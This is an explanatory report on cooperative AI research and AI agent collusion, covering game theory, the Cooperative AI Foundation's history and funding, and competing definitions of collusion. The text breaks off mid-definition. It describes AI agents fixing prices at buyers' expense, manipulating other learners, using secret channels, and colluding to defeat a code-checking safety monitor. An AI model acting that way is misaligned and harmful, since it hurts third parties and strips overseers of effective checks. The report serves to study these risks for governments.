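# Promoting cooperation between AI agents while warning governments about collusion

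## What cooperative AI research is and why it addresses governments

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how artificial intelligence can help people, organisations and AI systems reach outcomes that leave each of them better off. It got its name in 2020, and since 2021 it has had its own charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. Some of the researchers who want AI systems to cooperate better also write for governments, warning that AI systems may collude, which means working together against people. Both parts of the work use a few basic concepts, several from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

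### Agents and their principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Many of today's agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that lets the model act, see the result and try again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

Suppose an office manager has an agent that buys chairs, and a furniture supplier has an agent that sells them. The manager would pay up to $100 a chair, and the supplier would accept as little as $80. Any price in between leaves both principals better off than no sale, and the agents may find further gains, such as a discount in return for a later delivery date. Cooperation means acting together so that each agent does better by its own goals. A multi-agent system is a setting in which several AI agents affect one another's results. If the deal makes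 another customer's chairs arrive late, that customer is a third party. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) gives nearly the same example, in which a procurement agent negotiates with a supplier's fulfilment agent.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has already run a small version of this market. In its *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they would sell and buy, and each got a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods. In parallel runs, the company gave some people a weaker model. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when the stronger model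 sold it and for $38 when the weaker one did. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. However, they were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the result is a poor guide to how agents would behave for companies with real money at stake.

Such arrangements were still unusual in business in mid-2026. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the full study that the Australian department commissioned, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The main exception was programming, where one agent hands out sub-tasks to others under the same principal. Much of what follows therefore concerns a setting that researchers expect to become common but few companies have built yet.

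### The prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation needs study because people can fail to cooperate even when it would make everyone involved better off. The standard example is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested two people for a bank robbery and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole.

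Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". The table gives the game's payoffs from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B. Two players who each reason correctly about their own interest will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

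Repetition is the best-known solution. Suppose the two play round after round and value each round's payoff at a fraction γ of the one before. Each follows a rule called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating collects 3 every round, for a total value of 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects collects 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total value of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more. With these payoffs, players need only a modest concern for the future to sustain cooperation, provided each can see what the other did and expects to meet again. Conitzer and Oesterheld caution that this solution is brittle. Some games happen only once, and a repeated game usually has many stable outcomes, of which mutual cooperation is only one.

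The discussion so far takes the prisoners' side, but the prosecutor designed the offer so that they would fail to cooperate. If both stay silent, which is the best outcome in the table for the two players together, the prosecutor gets neither the testimony nor the two convictions. Most people would take the prosecutor's side against two bank robbers, but the table has no entry for the prosecutor or the bank. The same numbers could describe two shops that each choose between a high price (cooperate) and a low one (defect), with the customers missing from the table. Conitzer and Oesterheld note in a footnote that people generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between pricing algorithms can be a problem.

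### How the field got its name and its money

The name "cooperative AI" comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a paper by eight researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind. They thought AI research had spent too much effort on contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The field's celebrated victories had come in such contests, including chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft. Using keywords as a rough proxy for topic, they found that about 10–15% of machine learning papers' references on multi-agent topics were to work on pure conflicts, compared with 2% for economics papers. They argued that real life mostly consists of cases where interests partly agree and partly clash.

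They defined the new field as AI research that tries to help individuals, "humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". It was to focus on four cooperative capabilities. A car changing lanes in heavy traffic can illustrate them. The driver, human or AI, has to understand what nearby drivers are trying to do. It has to communicate that it wants to cross. The car behind may make room only if the first car can commit to moving on and not staying in its lane. All the drivers gain from institutions, such as traffic rules or a congestion charge.

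Dafoe and colleagues also wanted a new label because they thought "multi-agent AI" and "game theory", which described much of the same research, failed to convey its social purpose. The name "cooperative AI" was thus advocacy from the start. The paper did cover the potential downsides of cooperative skill, including exclusion, collusion and coercion, in a short section near the end.

"Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground" followed in *Nature* on 4 May 2021 and made a shorter case for the field. Dafoe wrote it with five co-authors, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research and needed a science of its own, according to a notice from one co-author's department at the University of Waterloo, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary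 in Nature* (2021).

The *Nature* comment also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, to which a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, had committed $15 million. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a page from the governance research centre where Dafoe worked, credits the 2020 paper with leading to the foundation's creation. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes it as a nonprofit that aims to reduce existential risks from conflict and from misuse of AI, and to improve the welfare of AI systems. It gave around $30 million in grants in 2025 and was an early investor in Anthropic.

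The Cooperative AI Foundation is a small charity. OpenCharities' page *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, which reproduces register data for England and Wales, lists six employees, an income of about £2.4 million and spending of about £1.7 million in 2024. The foundation funds research grants, PhD fellowships, workshops, contests and seminars. Its first listed grant was $500,000 to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Its 2026 seminar programme included a talk on how reputation sustains cooperation and another on auditing collusion.

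In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered a larger sum, in grants of up to $1 million each, with support from Google's charitable arm. ARIA is a British government agency that funds research. The call mentions new opportunities for cooperation, but its four priority areas (testbeds, the science of agent networks, secure infrastructure, and oversight) are mostly about understanding and controlling risks.

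The people involved are closely connected. The Cooperative AI Foundation's listed trustees include Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who both co-wrote the 2020 paper and work at Google DeepMind, and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. Much of the evidence on these questions therefore comes from people who helped found the field or whose work its founders fund, though this doesn't discredit the research.

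### Four things called cooperation

In this debate the word "cooperation" can refer to at least four different things, and writers do not always specify which they mean.

The two purchasing assistants are an example of cooperation between AI agents. Dafoe and colleagues expected such cooperation to differ from cooperation between humans because machines can exchange far more information, react faster to one another and develop signals that people find hard to read. The warnings about collusion are mainly about cooperation between AI agents.

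Cooperation between AI and people raises other difficulties. According to the same paper, self-driving cars that handled other automated vehicles well have struggled with human drivers who assert themselves by inching forward at a junction.

People can also cooperate with each other using AI as a tool or a go-between. Machine translation is a simple example. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, a summary of discussions at a 2024 retreat, describes a more ambitious one, in which two negotiating parties would each tell an AI mediator in confidence which compromises they could accept. If their positions overlapped, they would have a deal; otherwise, the system would erase what it had been told, so that neither side lost face. The foundation's *What would success look like* summarises another retreat, where participants wanted to try out new solutions of this broad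 kind with governments such as those of California, Taiwan and Estonia.

Finally, states cooperate on AI policy. More than 30 countries back the International AI Safety Report, a shared scientific assessment, and Australia's signals intelligence agency wrote guidance on AI agents with its partners in the Five Eyes alliance. This cooperation does not require AI agents to take part, so a government could want more of it and still want some AI agents to cooperate less.

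### Two messages and the case for public action

The researchers argue that developers should make AI agents better at cooperating, because agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can still produce results that every principal regrets. They also warn that governments should prepare for AI agents that cooperate with one another in ways that harm third parties or break the rules. In its 2024 summary, the foundation made both points in one sentence, writing that training should instil "pro-social cooperative behaviour while reducing possible collusive, coercive, or deceptive behaviours".

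A second game from Conitzer and Oesterheld supports the hopeful message. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part. People want it to be good, and so do the agents, but the agent that chooses the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. Each agent's score is the service's quality plus any bonus. If both choose 7, each scores 9, but an agent that drops to 6 scores 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0 and score 2. The result is the same with more quality levels, which can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the top quality. Making each agent share almost all of people's goals therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome once the agents interact.

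*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the foundation with several dozen contributors, directly addresses why governments should be the ones to act. It sorts the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and argues that many of them are collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from precautions but each company would rather leave them to others. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with AI developers as the players, and it is a reason to expect that companies left to themselves will do too little. The argument seems sound, but it does not establish how large the dangers are. Among other things, the group asks governments for research money, which its members have an obvious interest in getting.

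A standard way of identifying agents would support cooperation and help detect collusion. The office manager's assistant could check whom it is dealing with, which would make agreements easier to trust. An investigator could use the same identifiers to find out who is behind a group of agents whose prices rise together. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build the infrastructure that makes agents more useful, such as communication protocols, because it brings in revenue. They expect too little investment in tools for monitoring and for reporting incidents, and they see a case for public support there.

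Testing has a similar gap, because developers mostly test their systems in isolation, although the systems will meet other companies' agents once in use. Testing them together would require rivals to coordinate, which commercial secrecy makes difficult. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could broker such tests through their AI safety institutes. The same simulated market could then show whether agents miss deals that would benefit everyone and whether they collude at customers' expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which came out of a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls for evaluations that cover both conflict and collusion. It also proposes liability rules, insurance and procurement standards to encourage responsible behaviour and cooperation.

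Liability is probably where the law is least ready. Suppose the sales agents of two furniture suppliers both learn, without being told to, that matching each other's price rises is more profitable than undercutting. Legal responsibility for harm often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developers nor the suppliers intended the result or should have expected it, possibly none of them is liable. Courts have had few occasions to decide what a user or developer should expect of an AI agent. Even if that were settled, a court would have to divide the blame among several parties. The existing doctrine of joint and several liability may help, since it allows a victim to recover the full loss from any one of those responsible.

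## Why the same abilities support cooperation and collusion

Two sales agents that agree to charge a high price have to predict each other, exchange signals, keep to their agreement and punish whoever breaks it. Two agents that arrange to share a delivery van need the same abilities. These abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both helpful and harmful ends. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course on cooperative AI, applies the term to essentially every ability that gives an agent influence over others.

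### Understanding and communication

In the negotiation over office chairs, the seller's agent does better if it can estimate the most the office manager would pay. With a good estimate, it can detect that a deal is possible and keep negotiating. It can also hold out for a price just under the manager's limit.

Dafoe and colleagues describe a case in which understanding helps everyone. Suppose Ana wants to work on one research topic, ideally with Ben, and Ben will work on anything as long as Ana joins him. Ben will pick Ana's topic if he knows what it is, but otherwise he may pick a different one, and both end up working alone. They also point out that coercion depends on understanding, because it helps to know a target's weak points.

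Manipulation goes further than prediction because it changes what the other agent believes or learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one small language model to steer how another learned. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the steering model ended up scoring 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners scored 1 each. In a game that rewards coordination, the same method raised both models' scores from 1.30 to 3.96.

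Understanding can also undo cooperation. Suppose two players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma both know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten they have no later rounds to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Dafoe and colleagues note that players who cannot follow this reasoning far enough may go on cooperating. They also cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly. The same reasoning would undermine a cartel with a known end date.

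Communication helps when several outcomes are stable and the parties have to settle on one. In the stag hunt game, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In the version Dafoe and colleagues use, catching the stag together is worth 1 to each hunter, hunting hare is worth 0, and hunting stag alone is worth −1.2. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects −0.1 from hunting stag, and so hunts hare. Communication can change this. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best reply is to hunt stag too, and the speaker then does best by keeping their word.

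Two sellers who meet in the market every day have a similar problem. Their repeated game has many stable outcomes, and each seller has to guess what price the other is aiming for. A message that names a price helps them coordinate, just as the message "stag" helps the hunters. Agents built on language models can send such messages in plain English, so the hard-to-read signals that Dafoe and colleagues expected are a smaller problem than they seemed in 2020, provided the words mean what they appear to mean.

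The skills that agents need for honest communication can also be misused, because a good liar needs them too. An agent that deals with others whose interests differ from its own has to send messages that they accept as honest and recognise messages that are dishonest.

### Promises, threats and punishment

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other has said, so talking does not solve the dilemma. A binding promise does, because if A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B is choosing between 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and B cooperates.

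A threat can also be a conditional commitment. If an extortionist can bind himself to publish a company's files if and only if it refuses to pay, the company has more reason to pay if it believes him. In a research agenda on failures of cooperation between advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation notes that enforceable contracts seem to have made large gains from trade possible, but that the law typically won't let people arrange to go to prison if they fail to carry out a threat. So societies already restrict what people can commit to. The foundation also warns that research on credible commitment might make threats more common and more effective.

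Commitments can be dangerous even when nobody means to extort anything. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve and gets the 1.5. Each therefore wants to do it first, and if both do it at once, they crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes a version in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before learning that the demands are incompatible.

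Hammond and colleagues cite the real case of the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Because the system was automatic, the threat of retaliation was credible, but there was also little chance to stop it once something had triggered it. They point out that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents.

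The ability to punish can also support either cooperation or extortion. A norm is hard to maintain unless someone punishes those who break it. Grim trigger, the rule that kept the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperative, is a threat to punish forever. Even in a contract, each side accepts in advance a penalty for breaking it. Dafoe and colleagues mention file-sharing networks, where users at first refused to share with people who gave nothing back, and the software could later enforce the same rule by slowing down free riders. An extortionist uses the same ability against someone who has broken no rule.

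### Institutions, cartels and a pricing example

Institutions combine the other abilities and make them last. Ratings on a site such as eBay let strangers trade because each has a reputation to lose. Dafoe and colleagues note that reputation systems also help criminals trade on the dark web. A cartel is also an institution, with a rule about prices or quantities, a way to see who breaks it, and a penalty.

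How much this matters to everyone else depends on what the members agree about. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp through AI agents, and each lamp costs the shops $20. A hundred possible buyers want one lamp each. The most eager would pay almost $100, the next about a dollar less, and so on, so at a price P the shops sell Q = 100 − P lamps. Economists measure the buyers' benefit by consumer surplus, the total difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, which here equals (100 − P)²/2.

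If the shops compete hard, the price falls to the cost of $20. They sell 80 lamps, consumer surplus is $3,200 and profit is zero. If the agents agree on a price instead, they will choose $60, which maximises their joint profit, (P − 20)(100 − P). They sell 40 lamps and make $1,600. Buyers lose $2,400 of surplus, of which $1,600 becomes the shops' profit. The other $800 is surplus lost on sales that no longer happen, to people who would have paid more than $20 but less than $60.

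Now suppose the agents agree to share a warehouse and delivery vans, which cuts the cost of a lamp to $10, but keep competing on price. If competition passes half of the saving on to buyers, the price is $15, and buyers and sellers are both better off than they were at the start.

| | Cost | Price | Lamps sold | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $20 | $20 | 80 | $3,200 | $0 | $3,200 |
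| Agreed price | $20 | $60 | 40 | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| Shared logistics | $10 | $15 | 85 | $3,612.50 | $425 | $4,037.50 |
| Both | $10 | $55 | 45 | $1,012.50 | $2,025 | $3,037.50 |

The agents need much the same abilities to agree on sharing vans as to agree on fixing the price. They have to find each other, exchange information about costs, settle on terms and check that both keep to them. But the shops have more to gain from fixing the price than from sharing the vans. Once their agents are in regular contact about deliveries, agreeing on a price as well would bring in another $1,600. The total would then be lower than if the shops had never cooperated, despite the cheaper delivery. Even if sharing cut the cost of a lamp to nothing, the agreed price would be $50.

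The threat of punishment sustains the cartel, just as it sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the two shops split the profit, each makes $800 a round. A shop that charges slightly less than $60 takes all the buyers and makes almost $1,600 in that round. The other shop then competes forever, and the shop that undercut it makes nothing more. If each round's profit is worth a fraction γ of the previous round's, keeping to the agreement is worth $800/(1 − γ), which is at least $1,600 when γ is 1/2 or more. Two patient sellers can therefore hold the price at $60 without a contract.

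*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that one class of learning algorithms cannot sustain collusion in settings such as a market with two competing sellers. These algorithms consistently avoid choices that experience has shown to be worse than an alternative whatever the rival does. The agents abandon the highest prices first, then the next highest, until they reach the competitive price. According to the paper's conclusion, spontaneous cooperation is harmful in pricing but highly desirable when independent agents steer vehicles, route network traffic or divide up shared resources. Yet such an agent would presumably defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other player does.

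### The argument that more cooperation is good on balance

Dafoe and colleagues knew in 2020 that the abilities they wanted to promote could do harm, and they described three ways this might happen.

Cooperation can hurt people outside the group. Bidders can rig an auction, and a more united country may be more dangerous to its rivals. This is why societies forbid students from sharing exam answers and reviewers at scientific journals from asking authors for payment. In such cases the public benefits from competition, or at least from people staying independent of each other.

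Research on cooperation can also improve coercion as a by-product, for the reasons already given: understanding serves manipulation, and commitment serves threats.

Finally, cooperation often depends on coercion and competition, so it may be hard to teach one without the others. States uphold contracts, by force if necessary. Rivalry between groups is one of the main reasons that people, and other living things before them, learned to cooperate within groups. If developers train AI agents by setting teams against each other, the agents may learn to fight as well as to cooperate.

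The paper nonetheless proposes the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large, widely spread gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off on balance. Dafoe and colleagues offered it as a starting point and gave three arguments for it.

The paper starts from the fact that cooperation, by definition, benefits those who cooperate. It treats harm to outsiders as a second-order effect and argues that when many people become better at cooperating, the direct gains will often outweigh that harm. But a second-order effect can be larger than the direct one. In the lamp market, the price agreement produces a profit of $1,600 for those who make it, while outsiders lose $2,400. The paper acknowledges that the strength of its argument depends on the social context.

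A defender could reply that the hypothesis is about widely shared gains, and that the buyers would also get better at cooperating. The buyers might form a purchasing group and refuse to pay $60. But the 80 people who bought lamps at the competitive price lose $30 each on average, while each shop gains $800, so the shops have far more reason to organise. AI agents might change this, because 80 buyers' agents could negotiate as a group with almost no effort from the buyers. This is probably the best argument for the hypothesis, though it requires the buyers to have agents and the law to let them bargain together.

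Dafoe and colleagues also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. When two chess players both train, neither gains much of an advantage, but when two people both get better at cooperating, both benefit. They think that gains in destructive abilities often cancel out too, because of deterrence, and they cite the fact that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction.

This seems to be the weakest of the three. Gains only cancel out if both sides get them at about the same time. In Anthropic's market experiment, the stronger model got a far better price for the same bicycle than the weaker one did. If people's agents differ this much, some will consistently be better at getting their way. Equal gains may not cancel out either. In the game of chicken, two drivers who cannot commit to anything may both swerve and get 1 each, but if both throw away their steering wheels, they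 get nothing. The nuclear example covers only one period of history. According to the same paper, the Cuban Missile Crisis came close to catastrophe during that period, when diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process.

The last argument is historical. Single cells combined into organisms, and tribes gave way to cities, states and a global economy. Larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than small ones that relied on rivalry or exploiting others. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that better cooperative abilities will plausibly favour large, inclusive groups.

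Large groups have tended to win, but winning doesn't necessarily make people better off. According to the paper, competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, so the list of successes is partly a record of groups defeating or absorbing their neighbours, and it leaves out those who lost. It is also unclear how well the members of a larger whole do. A cell in an animal's body has lost most of its independence, and the success of animals is not a reason to recommend the same for people.

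The hypothesis is plausible where nearly everyone gains and nobody can impose large losses on others. It is much less reassuring about a period when some people have far better agents than others.

### If the gains go to AI agents and not to people

Dafoe and colleagues' definition of cooperative AI covers the welfare of both humans and machines, so it leaves open who should benefit. Two machines that help each other at people's expense would satisfy part of the definition but defeat what was presumably its purpose.

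When agents serve their principals faithfully, the principals get the gains. The lamp shops' owners receive the $1,600, and the buyers are third parties to the deal. People with weak agents, or none, are in the buyers' position in every such deal. This is a distribution problem, and governments have dealt with similar ones, for example through competition law.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the vertical problem of getting a machine to do what its principal wants from the horizontal problem of getting several principals to cooperate. Their field deals with the horizontal problem, but the hypothesis depends on somebody solving the vertical one. If agents pursue goals that their principals don't share, better cooperation between machines could leave all the people outside the cooperating group. The researchers' arguments would then work against people, because the direct gains would go to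 the machines, people's ability to resist would not have grown to match, and the larger cooperative group that wins might not include people.

The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts part of this argument in its course. A misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. The foundation considers this a good reason to take great care in advancing such abilities while alignment remains unsolved.

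A member of the foundation's staff recalls in a personal post, *Cooperative AI*, that the list of cooperative capabilities sounded dangerous at first, because deception, manipulation and extortion require the same capabilities. A commenter worried in particular that more cooperative AI systems might collude to defeat an otherwise effective safety measure. Suppose a company has one AI system check another's code for sabotage. The check is only useful if the two don't cooperate against the company. The staff member agreed this was a problem and said the foundation was inviting proposals on how to detect and prevent collusion.

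The post still defends the field, on the grounds that others are developing these abilities anyway. That is a reasonable argument for studying them but a weaker one for advancing them, because a lab could use it to justify work on almost any dangerous technology.

### Advancing the safer abilities first

If these abilities are coming in any case, researchers may still be able to influence the order in which they arrive. This idea is called differential development, and the standard illustration is that fewer people die on the roads if seat belts arrive before fast cars. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin applied it to cooperative AI in a March 2022 seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series. They argued that the foundation, of which Clifton is now a trustee, should concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously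 dual-use. They added that the foundation would need a rigorous way to define and measure cooperative intelligence to know whether it was succeeding, and that their own work on this was at an early stage. The foundation has made differential development a stated aim of its funding.

Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested some candidates for the safer list. They included commitments that take effect only when several parties consent, such as legal contracts, because threats are usually one-sided and few victims would consent to them. They also included trusted mediators, which can help people reveal information honestly without making it easier to deceive. Reputation systems and tamper-proof hardware that verifies observations might do the same. Another candidate was "cheap talk", meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody, because an agent that doesn't benefit from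 them can ignore them.

These suggestions are useful against coercion but much less so against collusion, because they protect the parties to an agreement and do little for anyone else. Everyone who makes a price-fixing agreement consents to it. A trusted mediator could collect the lamp shops' costs in confidence and recommend a price of $60 to both. The agents could also suggest that price themselves, using only cheap talk.

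Hammond and colleagues add other candidates, including agent identifiers, which would also let agents build reputations. An agent could still gain a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and then escape punishment, which will often be difficult. They also suggest commitments that agents can renegotiate when circumstances change, and limits on where agents may make commitments without a human involved. They concede that it will not in general be possible to fully separate the beneficial uses from the harmful ones.

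The Center on Long-Term Risk studies "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that make every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. They have equal chances of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, so war is worth 30 to each on average. If they instead commit to accept the result of a simulated war that both trust, each can expect 50, and neither has to concede anything in advance or agree on what is fair. However, agents that expect conflict to do little damage may demand more, so the researchers are studying how to rule that out.

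Even here, the benefits go to the parties. Two cartel members who disagree over market shares could settle the dispute with a simulated price war. They would avoid the losses of a real one, but buyers would lose their best chance of cheaper lamps.

The foundation says in its course that differential development is "easier said than done" and that it is not yet clear what it would look like in cooperative AI. One reason is that it is hard to identify a safety technology for a danger that has not yet appeared, just as few people would have thought of seat belts before the first car crashes. According to the course, researchers in the field consider the risks whenever they choose what to study or publish, and the foundation advises them to consult safety-minded colleagues when in doubt. Some also put a warning in their papers. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation between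 language model agents, recommends caution in using its results because agents might cooperate at others' expense. These judgements are sensible, but the people making them want to do the research and usually have funding for it.

In its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks to what extent beneficial cooperative abilities can be developed without equally advancing harmful ones. The foundation is therefore following a strategy while funding research into whether it can work. That is better than assuming the answer, but governments should not treat the strategy as an established safeguard.

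The same call distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). This may be a more promising basis for separating cooperation from collusion. The lamp shops' agents can't share a warehouse unless they are able to reach agreements, but a developer could try to train them to make agreements about deliveries and refuse to make them about prices. The developer would then need a way to tell acceptable agreements from unacceptable ones, and the foundation acknowledges in its course that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

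## Definitions that separate wanted from unwanted cooperation

A government that wants to forbid collusion needs a way to tell it from acceptable cooperation. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which rest on three criteria: whether the cooperation harms someone outside the group, whether the agents hide it, and whether it goes beyond what the people in charge of the agents allowed.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

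Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three categories by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

| | People want the agents to cooperate | People want them to compete or stay independent |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have the same goals | Failing to cooperate is miscoordination | Cooperating is collusion |
| Their goals differ but overlap | Failing to cooperate is conflict | Cooperating is collusion |

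Agents have "the same goals" here only if they win or lose together, so two agents that each want to win the same prize are rivals. Even teammates can fail if they follow incompatible conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

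Conflict, in this broad sense, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which one could be made better off without making another worse off. It includes waste such as using up a shared natural resource or mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Unfairness alone does not make an outcome a conflict. If A defects while B cooperates, A scores 4 and B scores 0, but the result does not count because nothing could raise B's score without lowering A's.

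Some agents have completely opposed goals, as in chess. Neither player can gain unless the other loses, so they have no reason to cooperate. With three or more players, two can still gang up on the rest.

Hammond and colleagues define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. If both prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma stay silent, they have cooperated from their own point of view and colluded from the prosecutor's, though the payoffs are the same. Whether cooperation is unwanted therefore depends on whom one asks, while whether two agents share a goal is at least partly a fact about the agents. Hammond and colleagues write of settings where "we do not want agents cooperating", which is clear enough for a market but does not specify who "we" are.

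They also expect many cases of miscoordination to disappear as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents' goals run counter to the result people want, and more capable agents will pursue those goals more effectively.

### A wider meaning than in economics and law

Collusion has no universal definition. According to Hammond and colleagues, economists and lawyers generally use the term to mean secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, usually in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. They also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves.

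The 2025 definition drops most of these conditions. It does not require intent, because it is hard to say what a simple pricing algorithm intends, or illegality, because existing laws may not cover what algorithms do. The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion also may not hold for AI agents. Two human sellers who reach the same high price without speaking have at least watched each other, but two copies of one AI model might reach it because they had the same training. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) adds that when agents communicate through non-human channels, it may be difficult to establish that they are colluding at all, let alone whether they are doing so explicitly or tacitly.

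A bigger departure is to apply the term collusion to agents that were never rivals. Members of a cartel have reasons to compete and profit by agreeing not to. But the AI system that writes a company's code and the one that checks it have the same principal, who wants them to cooperate on almost everything except letting bad code through. If they do let it through, Hammond and colleagues call them jointly misaligned and count this as collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate, gives the example of a classroom where some agents use a secret channel to arrange misbehaviour. It measures collusion by regret, which is how far the result falls short of what full cooperation would have achieved.

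Some economists define collusion much more narrowly. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) calls prices competitive if sellers would settle on them in a single round, which for the lamp shops means $20. Repeated dealings allow many higher prices, and these look like collusion if they hold because each seller threatens to punish the other for undercutting. Higher prices that hold without any threat are not competitive, but they do not look like collusion either. A buyer who pays $60 for a lamp has little reason to care whether a threat keeps the price there.

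The wide definition suits researchers who want to find dangers before any law covers them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, which describes research the foundation would like to fund, is broader still, covering what can go wrong when people don't want "or expect" agents to work together. But people may welcome cooperation they didn't expect, and a company that wants to obey a ban on collusion can't look up whether a given agreement is unwanted, so it needs a criterion for deciding.

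### Harm to third parties

In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), Foxabbott, Deverett, Hammond and two colleagues based the standard formal definition of collusion on harm. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), Foxabbott's group started with three things that people usually associate with collusion: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. They kept only the last, because the damage is the same whether or not the agents act secretly or intend anything.

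Their setting is a partially observable stochastic game, which runs over many steps, involves chance, and shows each player only part of what is happening. A policy is a rule that tells a player what to do given what it has seen. A joint policy, written π, contains one policy for every player. The utility of player k under π is

Uₖ(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that player k receives at successive steps, γ discounts later rewards as it did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and E means the average over everything that chance might bring.

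Now compare a baseline π with another joint policy π′. Let C be a group of at least two players (the colluders) and V a separate group of at least one (the victims). The joint policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

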